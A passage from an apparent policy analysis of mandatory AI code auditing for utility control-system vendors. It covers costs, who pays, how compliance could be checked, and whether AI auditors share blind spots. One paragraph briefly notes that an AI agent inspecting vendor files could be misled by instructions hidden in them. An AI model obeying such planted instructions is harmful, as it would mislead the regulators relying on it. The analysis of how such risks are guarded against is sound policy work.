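|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning for a year | $40,000 | $315, $800,000 | $500,000, $1.3 million |
| Triage per finding | 2 hours | Half an hour, $780,000 | Two working days, $1.4 million |
| Share of findings that are real | 50% | 20%, $648,000 | 94%, $1.12 million |
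| Fixing one flaw | 16 hours | 6 hours, $640,000 | 40 hours, $1.32 million |
| Releases per year | 4 | 1, $540,000 | 26, $3.04 million |
| Sites | 50 | 1, $448,000 | 5,000, $40.4 million |

The number of sites has by far the largest effect on cost. A company that runs its software in its own cloud has one place to update, while a maker of pump controllers may have thousands. Having more customers raises the total cost but lowers the cost per customer, from $16,800 at 50 sites to about $8,100 at 5,000, because the vendor finds and fixes each flaw only once.

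The cost also depends on the number of releases, which a law would control directly through its repair deadline. A 90-day deadline allows about four releases a year, so the vendor can bundle 50 fixes into each. A 14-day deadline could force a release every two weeks, and customers would spend $2.6 million a year installing them. Emergency patches for the few flaws that attackers are already using would cost much less than a short deadline for every flaw.

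The 20 hours per installation is the least certain figure, because there seems to be no good published average for industrial sites, which often have to test a patch and wait for a shutdown before installing it.

Every cost except the scan rises in proportion to the hourly rate for experts. Pesoli and colleagues use $100 to $250, and at $250 the example costs $2.04 million. A mandate could push rates up if vendors all tried to hire the same engineers in the same months. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs that every security team Krell had worked with had more repair work than it could finish even before AI added to it. Krell wants the government to fund repairs alongside Gold Eagle, which Krell says would otherwise send work faster to teams that are already behind.

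Triage time can make a cheap tool expensive. In the Snyk test, Claude Code reported 1.2 to 1.3 findings for each flaw it matched, and Codex Security reported 4.8 to 7.9. If each finding takes two hours to triage at $100 an hour, triage costs about $250 per matched flaw for Claude Code and at least $960 for Codex Security. Some of the extra findings may have been real flaws missing from the answer key, but someone would still have to check them.

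### The gap for small operators

If the 50 customers in the example shared the whole bill equally, each would pay $16,800 a year. For Fairmead, the fictional utility that serves 40,000 people, that is 42 cents per resident. A town of 500 people with the same controllers would pay about $34 per resident for the same patches.

Many such towns already struggle to pay for safe water. *Broke and On Their Own* (Walton, 2026) reports that small systems generally have the country's worst drinking water problems, including contamination, pipe breaks, low pressure and high water rates. A town council that has to choose between patching a controller and replacing a broken main will probably replace the main.

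The largest federal offer of AI tools to operators so far is the pilot in the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would provide $100 million from 2027 to 2031. Congress would still have to appropriate the money (Starks 2026, *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*). The United States had 49,138 community water systems in July 2025, according to *Threats to Drinking Water Call for Stronger Regulation and Enforcement*, an analysis of Environmental Protection Agency data by EDGI, a group that tracks environmental records. An equal split would give each system about $407 a year, enough for four hours of an engineer's time. Over five years, that would pay for installing one patch. The actual share would be smaller because power companies, hospitals and other operators could apply too.

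Operators would apply to CISA for the money, and the bill gives priority to those that are non-profit, publicly owned, rural or small. If each received $50,000, the pilot could help 400 operators a year, which is less than 1% of the number of community water systems.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, who introduced the bill, said that many communities lacked the resources "to pay for AI tokens to do the patching they need." But tokens are a small part of the cost in the example, and a small utility has little code of its own to scan. Anthropic's terms don't allow customers to use Claude Security on code licensed from third parties, so a utility like Fairmead couldn't use it on its vendor's software. The bill also covers technical assistance and repair, where the money would probably do more good.

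Other sources of help are small or temporary. The EPA announced $11.75 million for ten projects to protect water systems against cyberattacks and extreme weather, but only for midsize and large systems. The Texas pilot lasts six months, and its results will inform a possible national expansion (Sabin, 2026, *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*). Starks reports criticism that the pilot has no significant budget. Because the pilot may end in the spring, utilities can't plan their maintenance around it.

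A law could cut the cost sharply by covering only larger systems. Fewer than 10% of community water systems serve 10,000 people or more, but those systems serve 84% of customers, according to the policy site Legis1. At $8,000 a year each for installation, patching the control systems of all 49,138 community water systems would cost about $393 million. Patching only the larger ones would cost less than $40 million, although many of them run several sites and would pay more than $8,000. The pilot's $20 million a year would cover at least half of the lower estimate if it were spent on nothing else. But attackers who found the large systems better defended could turn to the small ones.

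### What regulators estimated for similar duties

Regulators have had to put a price on other security duties, and their choices about what to count made a large difference.

The European Commission's 2022 impact assessment for the Cyber Resilience Act put compliance costs at up to about €29 billion, or roughly 2% of the covered industries' sales of about €1,485 billion. That included design, testing and paperwork for products from baby monitors to industrial controllers, and AI audits would add to only part of that work. For NIS2, the Commission expected newly covered operators to raise their IT security spending by up to 22% in the first years, and companies already under the older directive to raise theirs by up to 12%. These percentages are less useful for estimating the cost to a town that spends almost nothing on security now.

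The closest American comparison is the Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified military information follow existing security rules. In its final rule of October 2024, the department estimated that the program would cost about $4 billion a year over 20 years. A small company that needs an outside assessor would pay roughly $105,000 for each three-year cycle.

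These figures cover assessing and certifying companies. The department mostly left out the cost of meeting the security requirements, because contracts already required contractors to meet them. Contractors who had never fully complied therefore faced a much larger bill than the official estimate.

An estimate for an AI-auditing law could go wrong in the same way. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to fix flaws, and American power companies already have to assess security patches. An agency could reasonably attribute the repairs and installations to those older rules and count only the scan and the triage. In the worked example, the law would then appear to cost $120,000, one-seventh of the total. The estimate should report both numbers, because an engineer has to install the patch whichever rule requires it.

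### Who ends up paying

A vendor that has to audit its code will try to raise its prices to cover the cost. It can do that fairly easily if its customers can't switch to another vendor, as is often the case for utilities with a 15-year-old control system. Under a fixed-price contract, the vendor's owners bear the cost until renewal.

Utilities then pass on the higher price and their own installation costs. A city-owned water company has to raise bills, ask for tax money or postpone other work. An investor-owned utility usually needs a state regulator's approval to raise its rates. Poor households spend a larger share of their income on water and power, so raising rates burdens them most. Paying through federal taxes would spread the cost more fairly and let the government direct money to the towns with the highest cost per person.

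Medicare sets what it pays for treatment, so an American hospital with mostly elderly patients cannot simply add the cost of patching to its charges. It would probably have to take the money from another part of its budget, unless Congress or the health department raised Medicare's payments.

Volunteer maintainers of open-source software cannot pass on the cost. Pesoli and colleagues point out that maintainers of many projects do triage on nights and weekends and never bill for those hours. The example's assumptions give a rough estimate of this work. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers by 2 November. At two hours of triage each, these would take about 10,000 hours, or five people working for a year. If every finding were real and took 16 hours to fix, the total including triage would be around 92,000 hours, worth $9.2 million at $100 an hour. That is an upper limit for these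 reports, since some are wrong and Stenberg finds that most fixes are quick. The estimate covers only one company's reports.

Some money is going to the maintainers of open-source software. Anthropic has a partnership with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help them process reports. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft of a US bill, includes a section on support for maintainers of critical open-source software. Pesoli and colleagues argue that the organisations that depend on the software should pay for the work on it, since they have the most to lose.

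That arrangement seems fair, but each company would benefit from a safer curl even if only the others paid for it. A mandate could solve this by requiring vendors to send a tested patch with each confirmed flaw in a component, or to pay into a fund for the project. The patch would often add very little to a vendor's costs, because the vendor has to fix its own copy anyway.

### What an avoided attack is worth

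To value an audit, an operator has to estimate the yearly chance of an attack, the harm it would do and the share of attacks the audit would prevent. The calculation for Fairmead can use the invented figures from the case for a mandate, which were a 2% chance each year of an attack that would cost the utility and the town $11 million together.

Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw. Pesoli and colleagues cite VulnCheck's count of 884 flaws first known to be exploited in 2025, 29% of which were attacked on or before the day they were published. A search for undiscovered flaws could have helped most in those cases. Multiplying the 2% yearly chance of an attack by 31% and 29% gives a 0.18% yearly chance of an attack that an audit might have stopped, and an expected loss of about $19,800 a year.

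Fairmead's share of the audit and patching would be $16,800 if the vendor had 50 customers, so the audits would need to catch at least 85% of those flaws to pay for themselves. With 500 customers, Fairmead's share would fall to about $8,900, and catching 45% would be enough. The utility's own expected loss is only about $1,800 a year, so it would not buy the audit for its own benefit in either case.

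These results depend on guesses that could be wrong. The breaches in Verizon's data happened mostly in ordinary companies, and water utilities may face different attacks. VulnCheck counted flaws rather than victims, and one flaw can affect a single organisation or ten thousand. The calculation also leaves out the value of the same patches against flaws that are already public.

Pesoli and colleagues argue that attackers choose the cheapest reliable way in, so an intruder who can't find a flaw may buy a stolen password instead. Some of the attacks that an audit appears to prevent would therefore happen anyway by another route. But AI is making flaws cheaper to exploit, so figures from 2025 may understate how many attacks will start with a software flaw in 2027. Anthropic turned a known flaw in the Linux kernel into a working attack for less than $2,000 in under a day, according to Help Net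 Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

Market prices are no better as a measure. In 2024 one broker offered $5 million to $7 million for exclusive, working ways to break into iPhones, while Google paid more than $17 million in 2025 for all the flaws that outsiders reported to it. An ordinary flaw in a pump controller has no comparable price, and exploiting it would harm residents who aren't part of the sale.

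Official estimates of benefits have similar problems. The European Commission expected the Cyber Resilience Act to save companies roughly €180 billion to €290 billion a year in losses from security incidents, several times the estimated cost of complying. That estimate depends on the total cost of incidents, which companies often conceal, and on the share that the law would prevent, which nobody could measure in advance. A year with few incidents after the law took effect wouldn't show how many it had prevented, just as the small number of computer failures in 2000 didn't end the argument over whether the year 2000 repairs had been necessary.

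A regulator can avoid some of the guessing by asking how many attacks a rule would have to prevent to cover its cost. If a serious attack costs $11 million, patching all American community water systems, at $393 million a year, would have to prevent about 36 attacks annually. Patching only the larger systems would have to prevent about four. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Cyber Threats Put Water Systems at Risk* (2026) counts dozens of water utilities that attacks forced to go offline, operate manually or suspend billing, but those attacks were spread over several years, and many probably cost far less than $11 million. On these numbers, a duty that covers every small system would be hard to justify, but one limited to the larger systems might well pay for itself.

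## Who would check that the duty was met?

The vendor in the cost example would spend $440,000 a year on audits and repairs. If nobody checked, it could save most of that money by running a cheap scan and reporting that it had found little. Regulators already check security duties in several ways, which differ mainly in who does the checking and who pays.

| Method | Example | Who checks | Who pays the checker |
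|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | US secure-software form | The company itself | Nobody |
| Sector inspection | Electricity standards | Regional audit bodies | Electricity customers, through a levy |
| Accredited assessors | Payment cards, defence contracts | Private firms | The company |
| Notified bodies | EU product law | Private testers that governments approve | The manufacturer |
| Supervised attack tests | EU financial law | Hired hackers, with a supervisor watching | The bank |

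### Signed statements

The cheapest method is attestation, in which a company signs a statement that it meets a requirement. From 2024, US agencies had to collect a standard form from their software suppliers. A senior executive declared on the form that the company built its software in a secure environment, used automated tools or similar processes to look for vulnerabilities, and let outsiders report them. Either an AI auditor or an old pattern-matching scanner would have satisfied the promise about tools.

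OMB withdrew the general requirement on 23 January 2026. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said it ignored insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form, but each now decides what assurance it needs (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026). The administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into federal purchasing rules (Crowell & Moring, *Software De-Simplified*, 2026). Vought had a point that the process was unproven, since nobody seems to have published evidence that the form made software safer, though the requirement had lasted less than two years.

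When inspectors have checked companies' own claims, they have often found violations. The Pentagon relied for years on contractors to report whether they met its security rules. In 2022 its inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Since 2018, federal law has also required water utilities serving more than 3,300 people to certify that they have assessed their risks, but not to submit the assessment. In May 2024 the EPA said that more than 70% of the utilities it had inspected since the previous September had violated basic parts of that law, and that some had never changed default passwords.

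A signed statement of compliance is more reliable when a false one can be expensive. Under the False Claims Act, companies that deceive the federal government to get paid can owe three times its losses, and an employee who reports them can keep a share of the money. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold agencies machines with vulnerable software while claiming to meet security standards. A former employee brought the case and received $1.9 million. The case did not depend on anyone having broken into the machines. The Act applies only where the federal government is the customer, so it wouldn't protect a town that buys pump controllers with its own money.

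### Inspectors who can fine

American power companies have much less room to judge their own compliance. Regional organisations audit them against NERC's standards, about every three years for the companies that run the grid and less often for others. Fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. In 2019 NERC fined one company $10 million for 127 violations of the security standards. NERC did not name the company, but journalists identified it as Duke Energy.

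Outsiders can't easily judge how well the system works. Companies report many violations themselves, partly because they can expect lighter treatment if they do. Since 2020 the regulators have also kept the details of security violations confidential, because attackers could use them. No cyberattack appears to have caused a blackout in the United States, but that was also true before the standards became mandatory.

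NERC's auditors mostly compare records with rules. This works for the 35-day limit on assessing patches, because auditors can compare a patch's release date with the date of the company's assessment. Bank examiners worked in much the same way when they graded year 2000 repairs. An AI audit also produces dated records, but those records can be complete even if the search was poor.

### Assessors whom the company hires

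Visa, Mastercard and the other card companies use contracts to make merchants follow a common security standard. The largest merchants must undergo an assessment every year, usually by an accredited firm that they choose and pay. Most smaller merchants fill in a questionnaire. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and two months later intruders began copying the details of about 40 million cards from its tills.

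That doesn't prove the assessor was careless, because a system can change the day after an assessment. Verizon, which also assesses merchants, found that only 27.9% of the organisations it studied in 2019 were still fully compliant at an interim check. An AI audit would go out of date whenever a stronger model came out.

CMMC, the Pentagon's certification programme, was supposed to replace contractors' own reports with outside assessments. Contractors would need a certificate showing that they met 110 security requirements. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) counted 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025, 290 of whom were qualified to lead a team. The Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials expected to waive the certificate requirement where necessary, and GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the programme's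 purpose.

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the phase of its CMMC programme that would have required outside assessments much more widely from November. *About CMMC*, on the Pentagon's website, says that self-assessments remain compulsory and that officials will carry out some assessments themselves. The Pentagon paused the phase mainly because of the burden on small firms, and asked for comments the same day. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said more than half of the respondents supported the decision, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Davies also wanted the programme to rely less on assessments of a single moment. A task force has since outlined short- and medium-term changes, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports.

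People disagree about whether assessors were scarce. Summit 7's *Are There Really Too Few CMMC Assessors* (2026) counts 1,924 certificates by July 2026, including 207 awarded that month. Summit 7 estimates that assessors could have done more than twice as many, even if half of them were inactive, and blames contractors who weren't ready. The company sells compliance services and has a financial interest in bringing the requirement back.

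The Pentagon had expected demand to peak at 16,610 certificates a year. The July rate was equivalent to about 2,500 a year. If every possible team had worked at Summit 7's assumed pace of two assessments a month, they would have completed about 10,400 a year. So there were probably enough assessors for 2026 but not yet for the peak. Summit 7 expected the number of assessors to catch up by the end of 2027, but it has heard that some assessment firms are now laying people off. Likewise, if a legislature postponed an AI-audit duty until there were enough auditors, few people might train for the job.

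The assessors need checking too. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third Party Organizations* (2025) found that the department had not effectively implemented its process for approving assessment firms. Two of the 11 firms examined had won approval without a signed agreement and code of conduct, according to ExecutiveGov. Assessor training also lags behind changes in standards. NIST revised the underlying security standard in May 2024, but CMMC still uses the previous version, and the bodies that run the programme told GAO that updating courses and exams could take up to a year. AI auditors would need new training more often than once a year.

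Self-assessment creates a legal risk for contractors. Lawyers Ramish and Prince (2026) warn in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* that the pause could expose more contractors to claims under the False Claims Act. Under CMMC, a company must affirm its compliance every year, and it now often does so without an outside assessment first.

### Notified bodies and attack tests

European product law uses notified bodies, private organisations that a government approves to test products before sale. The Cyber Resilience Act requires one for some products, such as most firewalls, but manufacturers can assess the great majority of products themselves. The Commission's 2022 proposal listed industrial control systems as needing closer scrutiny. The final list leaves them out, so a maker of pump controllers can usually declare its own compliance.

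In medical devices, notified bodies have missed fraud, and stricter rules have led to a backlog. The French company PIP made breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. The inspectors announced their visits, so staff could hide the evidence. The EU later required unannounced inspections and stricter approval of notified bodies. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new rules and received 1,990 certificates, and the EU had to postpone its deadlines by several years. Validation of cryptographic modules has a similar but milder backlog.

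Banks and other large financial firms in the EU face a more realistic test. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), supervisors select firms that must undergo a simulated attack, normally at least every three years. Researchers first study which criminals or spies would target the firm and how. Hired hackers then attack its live systems for at least 12 weeks, and only a small group inside the firm knows about the test. Afterwards the attackers and defenders review the attack together, and the firm agrees a plan for repairs. The supervisor certifies that the test followed the rules, not that the firm is secure.

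DORA's detailed rules for these tests date only from 2025, so they have little track record. The Bank of England has run a similar scheme since 2014 and publishes the common weaknesses it finds, which include badly configured systems and weak passwords. Such a test is hard to fake because the result depends on whether the attackers get in. But it follows only a few routes through a network and may never touch most of the code. It is also dangerous on a live water plant, where a mistake could change the chlorine dose, so testers would need a copy of the system.

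### What happens when the audited company pays

The best evidence on this question comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial, run with the state regulator, that kept 240 plants under the old rules and put 233 under new ones.

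Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements soon after. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Independent measurements put the real share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just under the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. The plants then cut their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules were more honest under the new ones, so hiring more honest people does not fully explain the improvement.

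Competition among auditors may make the problem worse. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett et al., 2013) found that New York State garages that test car emissions passed more cars when they had more competitors nearby. Approving many new firms would shorten a queue for AI audits, but it could also help vendors find a lenient auditor.

The Gujarat reform would carry over to software only partly. A regulator could collect a fee from each vendor, pay the auditors itself and choose them at random. It could also rescan a sample of products, which would cost little compared with the audit. But in Gujarat an engineer could put a second probe in the same chimney and find out what it was really emitting. A second scan of software reveals some flaws that the first one missed, but not how many remain. Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified auditors, and only a handful of firms may understand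 a particular controller. Vendors would object to giving their source code to an auditor they didn't choose, although the auditor could work on the vendor's premises.

The trial changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The Gujarat regulator could also close a plant or cut off its electricity, which gave owners a reason to care what the auditor wrote. The same reform would probably do less for a regulator without those powers.

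### The water inspections that states blocked

An agency also needs legal authority to inspect, as the EPA found in 2023. States already visit each public water system every three to five years for a sanitary survey of its water source, equipment and operation. In a memorandum that March, the EPA told states that "equipment" and "operation" included the computers that control a plant. A state that found a serious security weakness would have to make the utility fix it. States could inspect the systems themselves, accept an assessment by the utility or an outside firm, or use another state programme.

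Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa, joined by two associations of water utilities, asked a federal appeals court to strike down the memorandum. The states argued that the EPA had imposed a new duty without first publishing a proposed rule for comment, and had stretched a drinking water law to cover cybersecurity. The court suspended the memorandum in July while the case continued, and the EPA withdrew it in October, so no court ruled on the states' arguments.

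A similar attempt would be riskier now, because in June 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws. Congress could grant the authority explicitly in a few sentences, as the Water Cyber Shield Act would for utilities, though not for their vendors. CISA's authority over private companies is also narrow. It inspected about 3,200 chemical plants for security until Congress let the law authorising the programme expire in July 2023.

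### What an inspector could test

An inspector with the necessary authority would start with the vendor's records, and each kind of record has a weakness.

| Evidence | How a vendor could look better than it is | Counter-check |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of each scan | Invent them, or scan and ignore the output | Compare them with the AI company's bills |
| Model version | Use a strong model at its lowest effort setting | Record the setting and the tokens used |
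| Share of code covered | Have the agent open every file but test little | Ask which inputs it tried on the riskiest functions |
| Time to close findings | Reject real flaws as harmless | Re-examine a random sample of rejections |
| Planted flaws found | Compare the test code with the original and spot the changes | Use code that the vendor has never seen |

Suppose one vendor's weak model reports five flaws, and the vendor fixes all five on time. A competitor's strong model finds 200 flaws, and the competitor fixes 150 on time. The first vendor's closure rate is 100% and the competitor's is 75%, although the competitor has repaired 30 times as many flaws. Any rule that rewards a high closure rate will encourage vendors to choose tools that find few flaws. The inspector can counter this by scanning part of each product with a strong model and comparing the results with the vendor's.

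Inspectors would need to judge rejected findings carefully, because an honest vendor will reject many. In the November test on curl, only five of the 45 reported vulnerabilities were real. An inspector who treated a high rejection rate as cheating would punish vendors for good triage.

Planting known flaws in a system is the most direct way to test a search, but a small test is unreliable. If a vendor must find at least 70% of the planted flaws, a process that finds half of them on average has a 17% chance of passing a test with ten flaws. A better process that finds 80% on average would fail about 12% of the time. With 40 planted flaws, the weaker process passes less than 1% of the time and the better one fails about 4% of the time. These figures assume that the flaws are equally hard to find and that finding one does not help with the next. The mix of flaws also matters, because a vendor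 could pass a test made up only of simple memory faults while missing every faulty permission check.

The inspector could plant flaws in the vendor's own product, but a vendor with a copy of the original could spot the changes in seconds, and someone would have to make sure the altered version never reached a customer. Unfamiliar test programs avoid both problems, but a vendor may use its best model on the test and a cheaper one on its products. Volkswagen did something comparable when it fitted diesel cars with software that reduced emissions only when it detected a laboratory test. An unannounced test would help, as long as the vendor has to run it with the setup recorded in its latest logs.

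Evidence from flaws that outsiders find is harder to manipulate. When a researcher or an attacker discovers a serious flaw in a product, the inspector can check whether the flawed code was there at the last audit and rerun the tools of that time to see whether they find it. One miss means little, but a vendor whose audits repeatedly miss flaws that an ordinary tool can find is probably not searching properly. But outsiders rarely study obscure controllers, so some vendors would have no such record to check.

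### Enough people to do it

CISA is the obvious federal candidate to check compliance, but it has lost many of the people it would need. Nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the agency, have left or lost their jobs since January 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). The acting director, Nick Andersen, planned to hire about 300 people. In September, about 250 candidates were still awaiting clearance, and Andersen was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). If all 250 joined, they would replace about a quarter of the employees it has lost. The losses also worry states, which rely on CISA's regional advisers. *Sen. Warner probes whether cyber agency workforce cuts weakened state support* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June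 that Warner had asked whether the cuts had weakened CISA's help to states.

State regulators vary widely in their capacity to check cybersecurity. New York's financial regulator employs cybersecurity specialists and charges the firms it supervises for the cost of supervision. In January 2025 it fined PayPal $2 million over security failures that exposed customers' Social Security numbers. By contrast, the officials who carry out sanitary surveys of water systems are mostly engineers and health specialists with many other things to inspect.

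The number of inspectors needed would depend heavily on whether they visited water systems or the vendors of the control systems. As a rough estimate, if two inspectors spent a week on each visit, including the report, and worked 44 weeks a year, visiting the roughly 4,900 larger community water systems every three years would take about 75 inspectors. Visiting all 49,138 would take nearly 750, more than the number of assessors CMMC had certified by the end of 2025. If there were 200 vendors, which is a guess, and two inspectors spent two weeks a year with each, the work would take about 18 people. They would need to be much better programmers than the people who check passwords at a waterworks, and they would have to be paid much more.

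AI could do part of this work. An agent could read every log, rerun the test attached to each finding to confirm that the patch works, and scan a sample of the code. An inspector could then check all the closed findings, where a person working alone might manage 20. The regulator should use a different model from the vendor's and would have to guard against instructions hidden in the files to mislead the agent. People would still have to judge whether a vendor's reasons for rejecting a finding were honest, and defend fines in court.

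## Would reliance on a few tools create a shared weakness?

A mandate could create a monoculture, in which so many organisations rely on the same product that one fault affects them all at once. If every vendor passes its inspections with the same AI tool, any flaw the tool misses stays in every product. The required tools could also all break down on the same day, or the few companies that supply them could withdraw them.

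### What a second tool adds

Suppose two tools each miss 30% of the flaws in a program. If their errors are independent, both miss 30% of 30%, or 9%. If a flaw that fools one tool is also likely to fool the other, both miss more. For two tools with the same miss rate m, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always miss the same flaws. At a correlation of 0.6, both tools miss 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.21 = 0.216, or about 22%. For a program with 1,000 flaws, the results are:

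| Correlation | Flaws both tools miss | Flaws only the second tool finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 210 |
| 0.3 | 153 | 147 |
| 0.6 | 216 | 84 |
| 0.9 | 279 | 21 |
| 1 | 300 | 0 |

Even tools with nothing in common will make correlated errors, because some flaws are hard for any tool to find. Suppose half the flaws are easy and half are hard, and each of two tools misses 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones. Each tool misses 30% overall, and both miss about 15%, the same as at a correlation of 0.3.

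Reliability researchers worked out this effect in the 1980s, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies it to AI. AI models are also linked because they learn from much of the same public code. Standards for independent checking call for separate organisations, but those organisations can license the same model. The worst arrangement may be a vendor that writes and audits its code with the same model. Ghanem suggests comparing how often the auditing model misses the vendor's own flaws with how often it misses flaws planted by someone else. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet measured this directly across writing, defending and testing software.

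### How often models make the same mistakes

Outside security, there is strong evidence that AI models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve.

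Asking several models to vote may therefore give disappointing results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of them. Code auditors can use that knowledge better than a vote does, because when only one of 15 models finds a flaw, a test that triggers the flaw can confirm it.

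The closest test of whether AI models miss the same flaws in code is *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* by Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026). They gave eight models 265 real changes to open-source programs such as Firefox and OpenSSL, nearly all of which had introduced a flaw that somebody later fixed. Each model found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. All eight missed the same 23, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The results don't establish whether those flaws were harder to find, the models' shared training data was to blame, or the grading was too strict.

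The published counts also allow a rough check of the 0.6 correlation in the example. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol missed 117 flaws and its successor, GPT-6 Sol, missed 63, with 59 missed by both, which gives a correlation of about 0.56. The correlation between GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex Security running on the same model was about 0.71. Buying from different companies helped less than one might hope, because the models from xAI, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai that found the most flaws all missed the same 27. If their errors had been independent, they would have had only three or four misses in common.

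In about two-thirds of these misses, the model reported a problem in the right file but explained it wrongly, so an engineer following up on the report might still have found the real flaw.

Another test gives better evidence for mixing tools. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven models search 12 parts of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, without its source code. The models found 70 distinct flaws that still crashed a version of Windows nine months newer, and only 16 of these were found by more than one model. But overlap is naturally low when each model finds a small part of a large pool, and together the seven found only 58 of 228 flaws that Microsoft patched over those nine months.

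Mixing tools can also be cheap. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten inexpensive models could rediscover 95 published flaws. Four runs of the strongest model found 65 of them for $128, while 12 runs split among three models found 70 for $66. Simecek's team works for Aisle, whose own systems had originally found all 95 flaws, so the test leaves out flaws that AI tools in general overlook and probably understates their shared blind spot. All ten models still missed 11 of the flaws, nine of them in programs written in C.

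People may be the most likely to make different errors from AI tools. *PROBE* (2026) compared bugs that coding agents found with a list of bugs that human maintainers had fixed. For a typical bug type, the findings from two runs of the same agent overlapped about six times as much with each other as with the human list. When all nine runs found a listed bug, a different model also found it 87% of the time, compared with 5% when all nine missed it.

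Programmers working separately also make correlated errors. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers independently wrote the same program, and their versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, when about 115 would be expected if their errors were independent. Even with these correlated errors, running three programs and taking the majority answer cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

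### What an attacker can learn from the required tool

An attacker can usually rent the same tool the vendor uses. An attacker who knows of several flaws could run the tool on the code and keep only the flaws it misses. If a law made every vendor use that tool, those flaws would probably survive every audit until a better model came out. This attack would be easier against open-source components, whose code is public, than against a pump controller.

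Most attackers would find it simpler to use a stronger model than the vendor did. In Yang's test, GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, and missed only four that GPT-5.6 Sol found. If a vendor audited with the older model, an attacker with the newer one could exploit those 58 flaws. A regulator that tried to avoid reliance on a few tools by pushing some vendors towards weaker ones could therefore leave their products less safe.

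### A bad update on 8.5 million machines

The best-known recent failure of a shared security tool was caused by an update to the tool, not by flaws it missed. CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of attack. Early on 19 July 2024, the company sent Falcon's Windows users a file describing new attack methods. The file made the program look for 21 values, but the program had been given only 20, and it had no check to stop it reading past the end of the list. Falcon runs inside the Windows kernel, so the error crashed the whole computer, often again at each restart.

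CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had already crashed. Technicians typically had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, including about 7,000 at Delta over five days. Hospitals postponed treatment, and banks, broadcasters and some American emergency call centres had outages. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

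The 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of those running Windows, but they caused so much disruption because large organisations that provide essential services were especially likely to use Falcon. Compliance rules encouraged them to buy this type of product. A 2021 executive order required US federal agencies to adopt software that detects and responds to attacks on individual computers, the card companies' standard requires protection against malicious software, and insurers often ask for it. None of these rules required CrowdStrike's product, and Microsoft and others sold alternatives. Nobody seems to have measured how many customers bought Falcon mainly to comply. The case shows that a market can concentrate on a few suppliers even when the rules don't require any particular one.

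AI code auditing carries less of this risk because the tool works on a copy of the program. If the tool stops, the pumps keep running and the vendor loses some scanning time. The risk would be greater if a mandate also required AI monitoring software on the operators' own machines. Patches could also create this risk. If an AI tool finds a flaw in a component that thousands of products use, and a short legal deadline makes everyone install the fix in the same week, an error in the fix could cause failures in many places at once.

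### When the supplier or its government withdraws the tool

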